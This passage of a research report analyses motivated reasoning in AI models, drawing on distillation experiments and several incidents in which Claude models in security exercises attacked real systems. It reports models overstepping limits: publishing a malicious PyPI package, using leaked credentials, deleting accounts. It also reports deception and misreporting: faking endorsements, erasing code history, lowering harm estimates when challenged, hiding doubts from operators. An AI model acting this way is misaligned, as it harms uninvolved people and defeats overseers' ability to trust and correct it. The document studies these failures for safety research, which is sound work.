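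It could pass even through the first dataset, where every choice was allowed. Those dilemmas gave the teacher no rule to argue around, so the student cannot have copied an excuse for breaking one. Most likely distillation taught the student to favour gambles, and it began making excuses when it later met a rule against them. The same happened to Howe and Carroll's models, which also learned their preferences with no constitution present.

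An experiment by James Chua and colleagues, which Khursheed and colleagues describe, supports this reading. Chua's team trained models on examples of malicious behaviour that contained no reasoning. When the team then switched reasoning on, the models rationalised their misbehaviour. Researchers could run a similar test with gambles by training one student on the teacher's choices alone and another on the choices with their reasoning traces. If both students made excuses equally often, the teacher's arguments would have added nothing.

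Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from outputs that have no visible connection to those traits. This depends on both models starting from the same weights, so it might explain the results in the Qwen students but not easily those in the Gemma and Llama students.

Deleting the obvious examples of a fault from the training data may not be enough to stop it from passing from one model to another. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two faults in a version of Google's Gemini largely to the model that had written its training examples. The faults were confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the fault, but removing the prompts from the training data did not.

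*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that, even after filtering, a simple classifier based only on which words appeared could perfectly distinguish a biased teacher's work from the original model's. The biased teacher wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, compared with 65 for the original, and used fewer tools. The actions that survived the filter were, if anything, milder than the original model's, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious, but unsafe behaviour still transferred.

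Neither study concerned motivated reasoning, but together they suggest that a developer who wants to avoid it should examine the teacher as well as search its traces for bad arguments. *Imprinting* (2026) offers a stricter design for testing this. Its teachers differed in their attitude to harm but wrote only correct answers to the same science questions, so the students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. An equivalent experiment would train a student on correct science answers written by a teacher that favours gambles, then test the student on gambles that a rule forbids.

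### How far the results carry over

These experiments show that training can produce motivated reasoning and that one model can pass it to another, but they provide very little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it. The 92% in the constitution experiment is a share of the harmful answers from models rewarded for giving them. Half of the requests in that training used the mathematical disguise. Howe and Carroll rewarded the unwanted behaviour in every example, so their results can't show what would happen if only 5% of the examples were bad, a question they raise themselves. A model might make excuses in about 5% of cases, ignore the bad examples, or learn to recognise the users for whom excuses are rewarded.

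Howe and Carroll trained each model only once, give no error bars, and mention many other configurations that they tried but did not report. The results agree across five settings, so they are unlikely to be a fluke, but the exact shape of any one curve could easily differ in another run.

Howe and Carroll, Khursheed and colleagues, and koghuashvili trained models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems have. A more capable model might detect that its argument is bad, or it might write a better one. The large gap between the two monitors shows that a stronger monitor can recognise motivated reasoning in a small model, but not that it could do so in a model as capable as itself.

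The artificiality of the dilemmas probably matters more than size. A gamble can have a higher or lower expected value than the alternative, and people can reasonably prefer money now, so the model can always find a respectable argument for either choice, and no later event can prove it wrong. An agent deciding whether a server is real faces a question of fact, and clues can contradict its answer. The dilemmas also have no task to finish, since any answer completes them. A trained preference for gambles stands in for the goal, so applying the results to agents assumes that a goal set by a user would distort reasoning in the same way. The coding experiments avoid this weakness because the model breaks the rule in order to pass.

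### When the task needs the reasoning

Howe and Carroll's models could have answered every question without a reasoning trace. The researchers wonder whether motivated reasoning would weaken on tasks that a model can solve only by reasoning through them. Earlier research has found that traces on such tasks tend to be more faithful, but this doesn't answer the question, because a faithful trace can still record biased reasoning.

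*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared student models trained on mathematical solutions that a teacher model had written with and without seeing the answer beforehand. All the solutions reached the correct answer, but students trained on those written after seeing it scored 16.2 percentage points lower on a standard mathematics test. Most of the damage came from solutions that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Encouragingly, telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

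So reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers should discourage conclusion-first reasoning on tasks where the model needs to reason to find the answer, since a model that settles on an answer too soon will often be wrong. Conclusion-first reasoning carries no such penalty on a dilemma about gambles.

The same may hold for an agent's beliefs about permission, which need not be true for the agent to succeed. Training could therefore keep an agent's technical reasoning honest while its reasoning about permission becomes less so. A reader impressed by the technical reasoning might then trust the reasoning about permission too readily.

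An experimenter could test this by making the rule depend on a calculation. Suppose a model that favours gambles is allowed to recommend one only if its expected value is higher than the guaranteed amount. If the choice is between a guaranteed 90 dollars and a 40% chance of 200, the gamble is worth 80 dollars on average, so the rule forbids it. To recommend it anyway, the model must either get the multiplication wrong or argue that the rule does not cover this case. If it multiplies correctly and then argues for an exception, the preference has not distorted the necessary reasoning, but the model still recommends the forbidden gamble.

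## Incidents in which models took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, two Claude models attacked computer systems belonging to strangers while writing in their reasoning traces that those systems were simulated. Both incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system. Anthropic told both models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but did not say which systems they could attack. Another company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

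### A malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company during an exercise. By its 30th action, it had reached the real internet with login details it found inside the exercise. It also read a document indicating that one of the company's users regularly installed a Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Between actions 60 and 69, the model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional user to install it.

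To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address. It tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number to register with, and then for money to pay for one. Eventually it found a free provider that PyPI accepted, and it published the package about 1,300 actions after choosing the plan. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another when the session ran out of time, after 1,881 actions.

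At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then said it was fairly confident that this internet was simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports the model's reasons. The model did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although the certificates were genuine. It also took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. When scanners later installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

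### A replica of the whole internet

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through a different exercise, when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model discovered this at action 486. While looking for the machine, it reached the public internet. It then spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) considering whether this internet was real.

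The model had evidence both for and against being on the real internet. One certificate authority's fingerprint matched the genuine, publicly known one. But a well-known public file store was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for its indirect connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet.

The model then searched for other targets and scanned roughly 9,000, according to Anthropic's July account. It mistook the machines near its old target for practice systems assigned to other competitors and attacked several. It got into one, where it downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script. At action 1,238, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

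### Anthropic's July account and its correction

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It noted that practice networks often include realistic details, so realism was not clear evidence that a target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model, a research model, had stopped on its own.

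In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now thought that the models' reasoning had leaned toward concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. It called this biased reasoning and named recklessness as a second fault.

The July post already included Mythos 5's arguments about the certificates and the date. The correction came after a closer reading of the transcripts and a series of experiments on them. Other language models graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every label, so they trust differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

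### The same outputs without the task

The researchers got the out-of-context judgement by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident by itself and asking whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. They ran a similar test on the research model, using the evidence from when it was trying to settle that question.

| How the model read the evidence | Mythos 5 | Research model |
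|---|---|---|
| Real, during the task | 1% | 31% |
| Ambiguous or no view, during the task | 27% | 31% |
| Simulated, during the task | 72% | 38% |
| Real, when a fresh copy saw it alone | 79% | 66% |

Mythos 5's 1% consists of only three remarks in its reasoning trace. These spontaneous remarks are not directly comparable with answers to a question, because a model may take the internet to be real without saying so.

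We can allow for this by assuming that every ambiguous or missing view would have become "real" if someone had asked. Mythos 5 would then have read 28% of the outputs as real, still 51 percentage points below its fresh copies. The research model would have reached 62%, only 4 points below. The lack of a direct question cannot explain the result for Mythos 5, but it might explain nearly all of it for the research model. Assuming that every such view would have become "real" is extreme, though, because the research model was already considering the question and still called 24% of the evidence ambiguous.

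When the researchers replayed the testing period, the research model decided 75% of the time that the environment was simulated.

### What a sound reasoner would have expected

The fresh copies also had not seen the prompt, which said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A sensible reasoner would give that statement a lot of weight, and would then have some reason to think that a working website was fake. Training could strengthen this expectation, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations.

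Suppose each output is four times as likely if the internet is real as it is if the internet is simulated. A fresh copy that starts with even odds will give "real" a probability of 80%. A model that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of "simulated" will still give "simulated" about 96% after the same output. The percentages in the table therefore depend on both the starting odds and how the model weighed the evidence. A fairer comparison would give fresh copies the original prompt along with each output.

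Four such clues would reduce the probability that the environment was simulated to 28% if they were independent, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions after it reached the internet. But the real clues were not independent. Anyone who had built a convincing copy of one website might well have built others, so a model that accepts the idea of a thorough replica can explain almost any realistic page as part of it.

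That idea would require the replica to contain a great deal. A practice network could easily include a fake package registry, but it is much less likely to also include many email providers, several payment processors and various companies' package scanners. Each additional service should have made the replica less plausible, but Mythos 5 took the number of real domains it found as a sign of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

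The model's argument from the date fails whatever odds it first gave to being in a simulation. A model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so it should expect a real clock to show a later date. A clock showing 2026 is roughly as likely on a real system as on a simulated one, so it should leave the odds unchanged. The model may still have made an honest mistake, because models can be confused about the date even when it doesn't affect their task.

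The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access for its own capture-the-flag test. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and called the project's maintainer a "persona".

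Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, asked several models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. In some answers, for example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain its mistakes.

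Every invalid argument supported the same conclusion, which may be a sign of motivated reasoning, but an honest reasoner with a strong expectation would also make most of its mistakes in one direction. And because the maintainer was real, a careless argument for "real" would have led to the right answer and might have been harder to notice.

Other models' responses to Mythos 5's transcript are better evidence against the idea that it drew a reasonable conclusion. Anthropic gave eight models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the package, then sampled the next turn. Mythos 5 held back only 23% of the time, while all eight held back more often and two did so every time. They had the same prompt and clues, so the context did not force them to go on. However, they may have started with different expectations, and they were continuing another model's work instead of their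 own.

### Doubts that faded without new evidence

Mythos 5 grew more confident that it was in a simulation even as evidence against this accumulated. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. If the model had simply started with a strong expectation that it was in a simulation, its confidence should have been highest at the beginning and fallen as the evidence accumulated.

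At first the model admitted only that an action *might* have an effect. Later it stopped admitting even that, although it had by then seen far more of the real internet. This change is very hard to explain if the model honestly expected to be in a simulation.

The changes depended partly on the text in the model's context. When a transcript becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. After the first compaction, at about action 870, the model almost stopped acknowledging any real effect. After the second, at about action 1,690, the rate of acknowledgment jumped to around 40% before settling near 30%. A summary adds no new evidence about the outside world, so the model's belief should not have jumped if it depended only on evidence.

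Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar drift in the AISI case. Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often as it continued with the task, even when the summary repeatedly stated that the maintainer was real. A model's earlier text influences what it writes next, and this would produce the drift even without a motive.

Anthropic also varied who would supposedly read the answer. When the question came as a private note that the operators would not see, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, up from 13%. A prior belief about the internet should not depend on the audience, so the objection does not explain this difference. But the result is more about what the model reports than how it interprets the evidence. Hiding doubts from operators is closer to deception than to motivated reasoning, and Mythos 5's internal activations also provide weak evidence of doubts it did not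 write down.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model was excusing what it had just done. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers given right after a dangerous action and 17% of answers given at other times. That difference is too small to conclude much from.

At action 81, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target belonged to a real third party, and it answered 5%. They pointed out that it had said it would not take the step if the target were real, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1–2% or less. It added that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not the harmful one.

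Mythos 5 lowered its estimate after the researchers pointed out that the estimate was a reason to stop, though they had given it no new evidence about the target. Across all the cases in which it first admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when asked why it was continuing, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

Of all the tests on Mythos 5, this comes closest to showing a conclusion shift to favor finishing the task. A strong expectation can justify an estimate of 5% or 1%, but it can't justify lowering 5% to 1% because 5% was awkward. The main weakness is that the model may revise any small estimate when challenged. To check this, the researchers could ask another group of copies to reconsider the 5% without mentioning the decision to proceed. If those copies lowered it just as often, the downside of stopping would not be the cause.

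### Stronger evidence and the same actions

If Mythos 5 acted because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. Anthropic tested this by resampling from action 58, when the model was only exploring the systems it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. The researchers edited the text just before each action, adding details such as real or fake certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns.

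At action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with the realistic details, up from about 11% without them. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whatever the researchers had added. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, depending on the condition. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless".

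The 88% figure suggests indifference, but it counts the runs in which the model mentioned a possibility, not how likely the model thought it was. When the researchers ended the runs with a question about real-world impact, only 17% of answers acknowledged any when the runs had included realistic details, compared with 10% when nothing had been changed, and the margins of error overlap. A model with a strong honest expectation might have noted the clue, adjusted its estimate slightly and continued, so the result is not clear evidence of indifference.

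A direct statement had a much larger effect. When the researchers inserted a line into the preceding output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four clarifications, the model more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. It still did so in 3 of 25 runs when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

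If a model says the victim is real when asked, an honest belief that it was in a simulation cannot easily explain its attacks. But the question was put to the model in different runs from the attacks, and a direct question draws attention to something the model may never consider while working on a task. Many of the attacking runs contained no reasoning about harm. In those runs, the model may have been able to tell that the victim was real but not done so, which is different from distorting the evidence to conclude that the victim was simulated.

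One line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, while 16 clarifications did not stop it in AISI's. The cases differed in many ways, but the position of the text is a likely reason for the different results. Anthropic's line came immediately before the decision, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a summary that the model read before it resumed work.

### Reminders that wore off

Anthropic measured how the position of a reminder affected Mythos 5's behavior. At points near the model's harmful actions, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. Without this message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, in 45% with two turns, and in 40% with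 three.

The researchers call this a momentum effect and suspect it also influenced how the model read new evidence. They saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth. A rule about scope applies whether or not the internet is simulated, so a prior belief about the internet does not explain why the reminder's effect faded.

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers edited the transcript. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, Mythos 5 wrote them without having seen any reminder. The edited transcript would then show a model that had read the rule and ignored it for three turns, and a system that continues text would tend to keep ignoring it. In a natural run, 90% of copies would have stopped before producing such a transcript.

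An experimenter could test whether a model's tendency to continue its earlier behaviour is stronger when that behaviour helps finish the task. The test would insert three turns in which the model carefully checks who owns each system, then offer it a shortcut through an out-of-scope system. If the model kept checking as persistently as Mythos 5 kept attacking, the effect would simply be consistency with earlier turns. If it was less persistent in checking, something would be pushing it toward finishing the task.

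### A way to stop

The research model's behaviour depended more on what it took to be true. Anthropic resampled the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company, allowing up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these runs, so the ending that had looked encouraging in July was probably luck. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other details look fake.

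The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model backed off in 0% of runs when they wrote that the internet was simulated, 100% when they wrote that the situation was real, and 14% when the opening was neutral. Here the stated belief did seem to control the action, although a model may simply follow any sentence placed at the start of its reasoning.

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in each further set of ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping the attack within 100 actions. But if it carried over the same reasoning from one set to the next, it could have continued indefinitely. The researchers do not know which is closer to the truth.

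The model also seemed to accept that it should not attack real systems. When asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Its objection to attacking real systems rarely stopped it because it could conclude that the target was simulated and the objection did not apply.

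Anthropic then added instructions telling the model that if a failure in the environment made the task impossible, it could end the task without a penalty by using a command and giving a valid justification. The model quit within four turns in every run resampled from the point where it found its target dead, and within ten turns in 40% of runs resampled from the point where it was considering whether the internet was real.

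This is the closest either incident comes to a reversal test. In the original run, the model had no approved way to give up, and it could acceptably continue only if it concluded that the environment was simulated. When it was given an approved way to quit, it no longer needed that conclusion, and it often quit. A general belief that everything is a simulation would not explain this, since a model with that belief could have kept attacking without thinking it was doing harm.

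But the new instructions also mentioned failures in the environment, which gave the model an ordinary explanation for the missing target. A model that accepted this explanation had less reason to look elsewhere. The experiment also recorded whether the model quit, not how it interpreted the clues. A stronger version would mention possible failures in both conditions, offer the exit in only one, and compare how the model interpreted the same certificates and response times. If the model identified more of them as real when it was free to quit, the pressure to finish would have affected its interpretation.

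Another experiment points to the same pressure. When the researchers replayed the testing period with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model read the evidence correctly and never attacked those targets, but it always went on to search for others that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching will eventually find a real system that looks simulated, even if it judges each one fairly.

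When later asked whether it had been biased, the research model conceded the point at least partly in every response, and in 28% it also changed its conclusion to "real". One response even called its uneven standards of proof motivated reasoning. These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question included the accusation that the model had treated signs of a simulation as decisive while explaining away signs of reality. A sycophantic model would have agreed whether or not the accusation was true.

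### Indifference or a bent belief

A belief biased toward finishing the task explains the research model's behavior better than indifference does. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, which an indifferent model would have had no reason to do. It also stopped reliably when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real. The size of the bias is uncertain, because the clues were mixed and the comparison with fresh copies of the model is weak.

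Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real after it reached the internet. At five points, it responded to signs that they were real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was in a simulation. Anthropic points out that it was not considering a harmful action at any of those points, so these remarks may reflect only a practical interest in what worked. Its doubts that it was in a simulation also peaked just after it had chosen the plan, yet it carried on. If its actions had depended on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, it should have been most hesitant then.

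Complete indifference to whether the target was real does not explain the model's behavior either. After one unambiguous line ruled out the original route, the model in some runs looked for a simulated alternative, which would have been pointless if it were indifferent. It would also have had no reason to argue, at action 82, that the internet was fake.

The best explanation is probably that Mythos 5 was indifferent to whether the environment was real until it had proof. It behaved as though any remaining possibility of a simulation were enough permission to continue. This is an extreme form of the "Can I believe this?" standard that people apply to welcome claims. It explains why realistic clues changed what the model wrote more than what it did, and why an explicit statement changed both. The AISI attacks, which continued after 16 clarifications, suggest that even proof might not stop a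 model that is far enough into a task.

On this account, the sentences about a simulation only had to keep that possibility open, not express a settled belief. They were convincing enough to mislead one of Anthropic's own monitors. An honest reasoner with the same strong expectation would have treated a 5% chance of attacking a stranger as a reason to check, but Mythos 5 lowered the estimate instead.

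## Incidents in which models assumed permission or overstepped limits

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and never concluded that the company was simulated. In its reasoning traces, it described the website as real and its users as real people. Its mistake was about permission, and training seems to reward accuracy least for beliefs of that kind.

### A company with the right name

In the exercise, Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. The model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company, and found a real company with a nearly identical name. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access but, as in the Mythos 5 exercise, had not said which systems it could attack. Over the next 150 or so actions, the model downloaded every user's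 email address, read user data, deleted an account and collected chat histories. It stopped when the service stopped responding.

The model argued that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the website from the exercise network and the name matched. Both reasons are weak. Once the model had accepted that the website was real, an open internet connection explained its access at least as well as an arrangement with the organisers did. The name matched because the model had searched for that name.

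Another clue was misleading. Three other runs of the same exercise attacked the same company, whose user list already contained entries such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Late in the run, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database to serve as the answer. An honest investigator might have concluded the same from such an entry, but the model had already been inside the system for some time.

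Anthropic paused the transcript at points throughout the attack and asked the model what it thought it was doing. In 89% of answers the model said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the system. It was unsure in the remaining answers on both points. When it had to divide its confidence among three descriptions of the target, it gave an average of 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to an unrelated real company.

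The first two figures add up to 74%, close to the share of answers that claimed authorisation, so the model's stated beliefs were roughly consistent. But they left about a one in four chance that it was attacking strangers, which is far too high to accept before deleting someone's account, whatever produced the estimate.

### Asking who gave permission

Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system. The model conceded every time that the authorisation did not extend that far. In one exchange, it first gave a 95% probability that it was authorised, reasoning that taking part in the exercise was itself authorisation. After the second question, it wrote that it should have stopped as soon as it reached a real system, and that it had probably deleted a real user's record.

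The second question was strongly leading, so a sycophantic model would also have conceded. Anthropic could check this by asking the same question of copies attacking a company that had agreed to take part. If those copies also gave up their claim, the concession would show only that the model yields to pressure. Still, nobody had granted permission, and the model could work this out once someone raised the question. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model's reasoning included unprompted questions about ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of runs.

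Anthropic also added different clues to the transcript and measured how often the model acted against the company.

| Added clue | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
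| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages appear to be based on 48 runs, so the first two conditions would differ by one run. The registration record made no difference, as Anthropic expected, because the model already thought the company was real. The banner reduced the more aggressive actions, probably to one run.

The model mostly didn't dismiss the banner as part of the setting, though it could have if it had been determined to find an excuse, much as Mythos 5 explained away signs of the real internet. This counts against a strong bias toward believing that it had permission. However, the clues appeared close to the decision, which is also where reminders worked best on Mythos 5.

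Other models did not always make the same assumption. Anthropic gave nine models the transcript up to the point where Opus 4.7 discovered the company, then sampled the next turn. Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time, Opus 5 a little under half the time, and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. Nearly all of them recognised that the company was real, so they probably differed in how careful they were about permission.

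### A model that tried to quit

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already attacked a third party in January 2026, in another exercise from the same supplier. The model accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to stop seven more times.

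In between, the model explored the network and got into someone else's machine. It found a password there, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make its own access easier, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

This model described the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. It never called its surroundings simulated, and no passage questioned whether it was allowed to attack the machines. Only 1% of passages considered that the machines might belong to someone unrelated to the exercise. These all came at one point in the run, where the model wrote that the machines could be random cloud systems. Several hundred actions later, it noticed that the machines had all started at the same time and took this as a sign that they had just been set up for the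 exercise. When asked about its authority, it always said that its authority came from the exercise.

Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, so it was not determined to finish the task no matter what. Its attacks are better explained by the options it had left when it could not quit. The internal research model, described in the previous section, often quit when Anthropic gave it an approved way to do so. Opus 4.6 looked for a way to quit without being prompted, but the exit didn't work. Believing that "these machines belong to the exercise" made it acceptable to the model to keep working, but the broken exit did not force it to attack anything. Anthropic's assessment is preliminary, and this case worries it less than the other three, partly because the model tried to stop.

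### Is an unexamined assumption motivated?

Motivated reasoning, as defined earlier, shows in how a model interprets evidence, but Opus 4.7 hardly interpreted the evidence about permission. Negligence seems the better word, because it is a failure to take care and requires no motive.

A motive can also determine which questions a reasoner asks. In Ditto and Lopez's card experiment, people who disliked the student didn't misread the cards, but they stopped looking at them sooner. A model would show the same bias if it checked only the assumptions that kept it from finishing the task. A reader of its trace would find no bad argument, because the flaw would be a question the model never asked.

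The 1.5% is how often Opus 4.7 questioned permission when having it was convenient, and nobody has measured the comparison rate for when having it was inconvenient. An experimenter could give the model the same network and company but a different job, such as listing every outside business that the exercise network can reach by mistake. Assuming that the company had agreed to take part would then leave the list incomplete. If the model still made that assumption without checking, it would be negligent. If it instead investigated who owned the site, its failure to question permission in the original task would look motivated. Both prompts would have to mention that outside businesses might be reachable, since that fact alone is a reason to check.

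Until someone runs such a test, negligence is the safer description of Opus 4.7's behavior, because it accepted a convenient assumption but didn't defend it when the evidence went against it. The early Opus 4.6 is harder to classify because it raised the right doubt and then dropped it.

### The UK test

The AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project ran without the usual safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the test covered seven models and 122 runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

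In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub and looked for a project there to compromise. It chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, evaded GitHub's sign-up checks and submitted a malicious change. An outside developer publicly warned that the code was malicious. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the model then rewrote its code history to remove the evidence, called the malicious content an accident, and posted fake endorsements timed to look independent. The maintainer never approved the change, and the model kept trying until it ran out of tokens.

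A model could deceive a person while sincerely believing that the person is a scripted character, because tricking characters can be part of such an exercise. But the stranger's warning was evidence against that belief, because a script is less believable if it includes a vigilant passer-by.

Some tasks in the test also contained an error that put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network anyway in 7 of the 10 runs with these faulty instructions. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said the lack of an apparent solution had "pushed" the models toward more transgressive approaches. AISI had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The incentive account predicts the most rule-breaking when a test has no legitimate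 solution. A model could also reasonably suspect that a rule that makes the task impossible is a mistake, though the careful response would have been to report the contradiction.

One defence of the models in Anthropic's exercises is that the prompt called the environment a simulation. That defence does not apply to the UK test. The system prompt that Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce from it describes a competition but does not mention a simulation or a closed network. It even tells the model to install extra software if needed, which usually requires an internet connection.

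### One premise, two conclusions

AISI and Anthropic each published a report on the case on 23 October 2026. In the AISI report, Järviniemi and colleagues list the invalid arguments that Mythos 5 gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real. Several are implicitly arguments about permission. In 34% of its answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must control the maintainer. In 26%, it pointed out that its other routes were blocked. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider. For example, it wrote in one answer, "A CTF can't hinge on the cooperation of a stranger's real account".

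Mythos 5 reasonably assumed that responsible designers would not require an attack on a stranger. That could mean either that the maintainer was not a stranger or that attacking the maintainer was not the intended solution. Mythos 5 drew the first conclusion, which let it continue, and so treated an ethical objection to the attack as evidence that the attack was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues call the argument circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

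In one replay, Opus 5 asked itself whether the GitHub route was "actually the lab's intended path" and listed evidence on both sides, including that nothing linked the maintainer's projects to the exercise. Although it had raised the right question, it later reached the unsound conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether new evidence could explain why Mythos 5 increasingly called the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. They gave Opus 5 the results of Mythos 5's commands, but not its reasoning, from 25 replayed runs. Opus 5 judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in 6, and supported a link in only 1. Over the same turns, the number of invalid arguments in Mythos 5's answers rose. By Opus 5's assessment, then, Mythos 5's belief mostly moved against the evidence.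 A simulator produced the command results, so they might have looked fake to Mythos 5, but its reasoning considered that possibility in only 9% of the runs.

### Where the two reports differ

AISI and Anthropic broadly agree about what went wrong with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning probably favoured conclusions that let it complete the task in an acceptable way. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the UK case about as serious as its own Mythos 5 incident, which it had attributed to biased reasoning and recklessness.

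AISI also suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This would explain why the model could say that an attack would harm a real person and then attack when it resumed work. Most of the other models AISI tested did the same when the question was about harm. But when AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the size of the inconsistency depends partly on the wording of the question.

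A model might generalise poorly without motivated reasoning if it never applies its knowledge of harm while working on a task. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The remaining runs are more like Opus 4.7's, which didn't mention permission, than Mythos 5's, which argued that the environment was a simulation. In AISI's wider simulated test, some models did address permission, but took a routine message telling them to continue as authorisation to attack.

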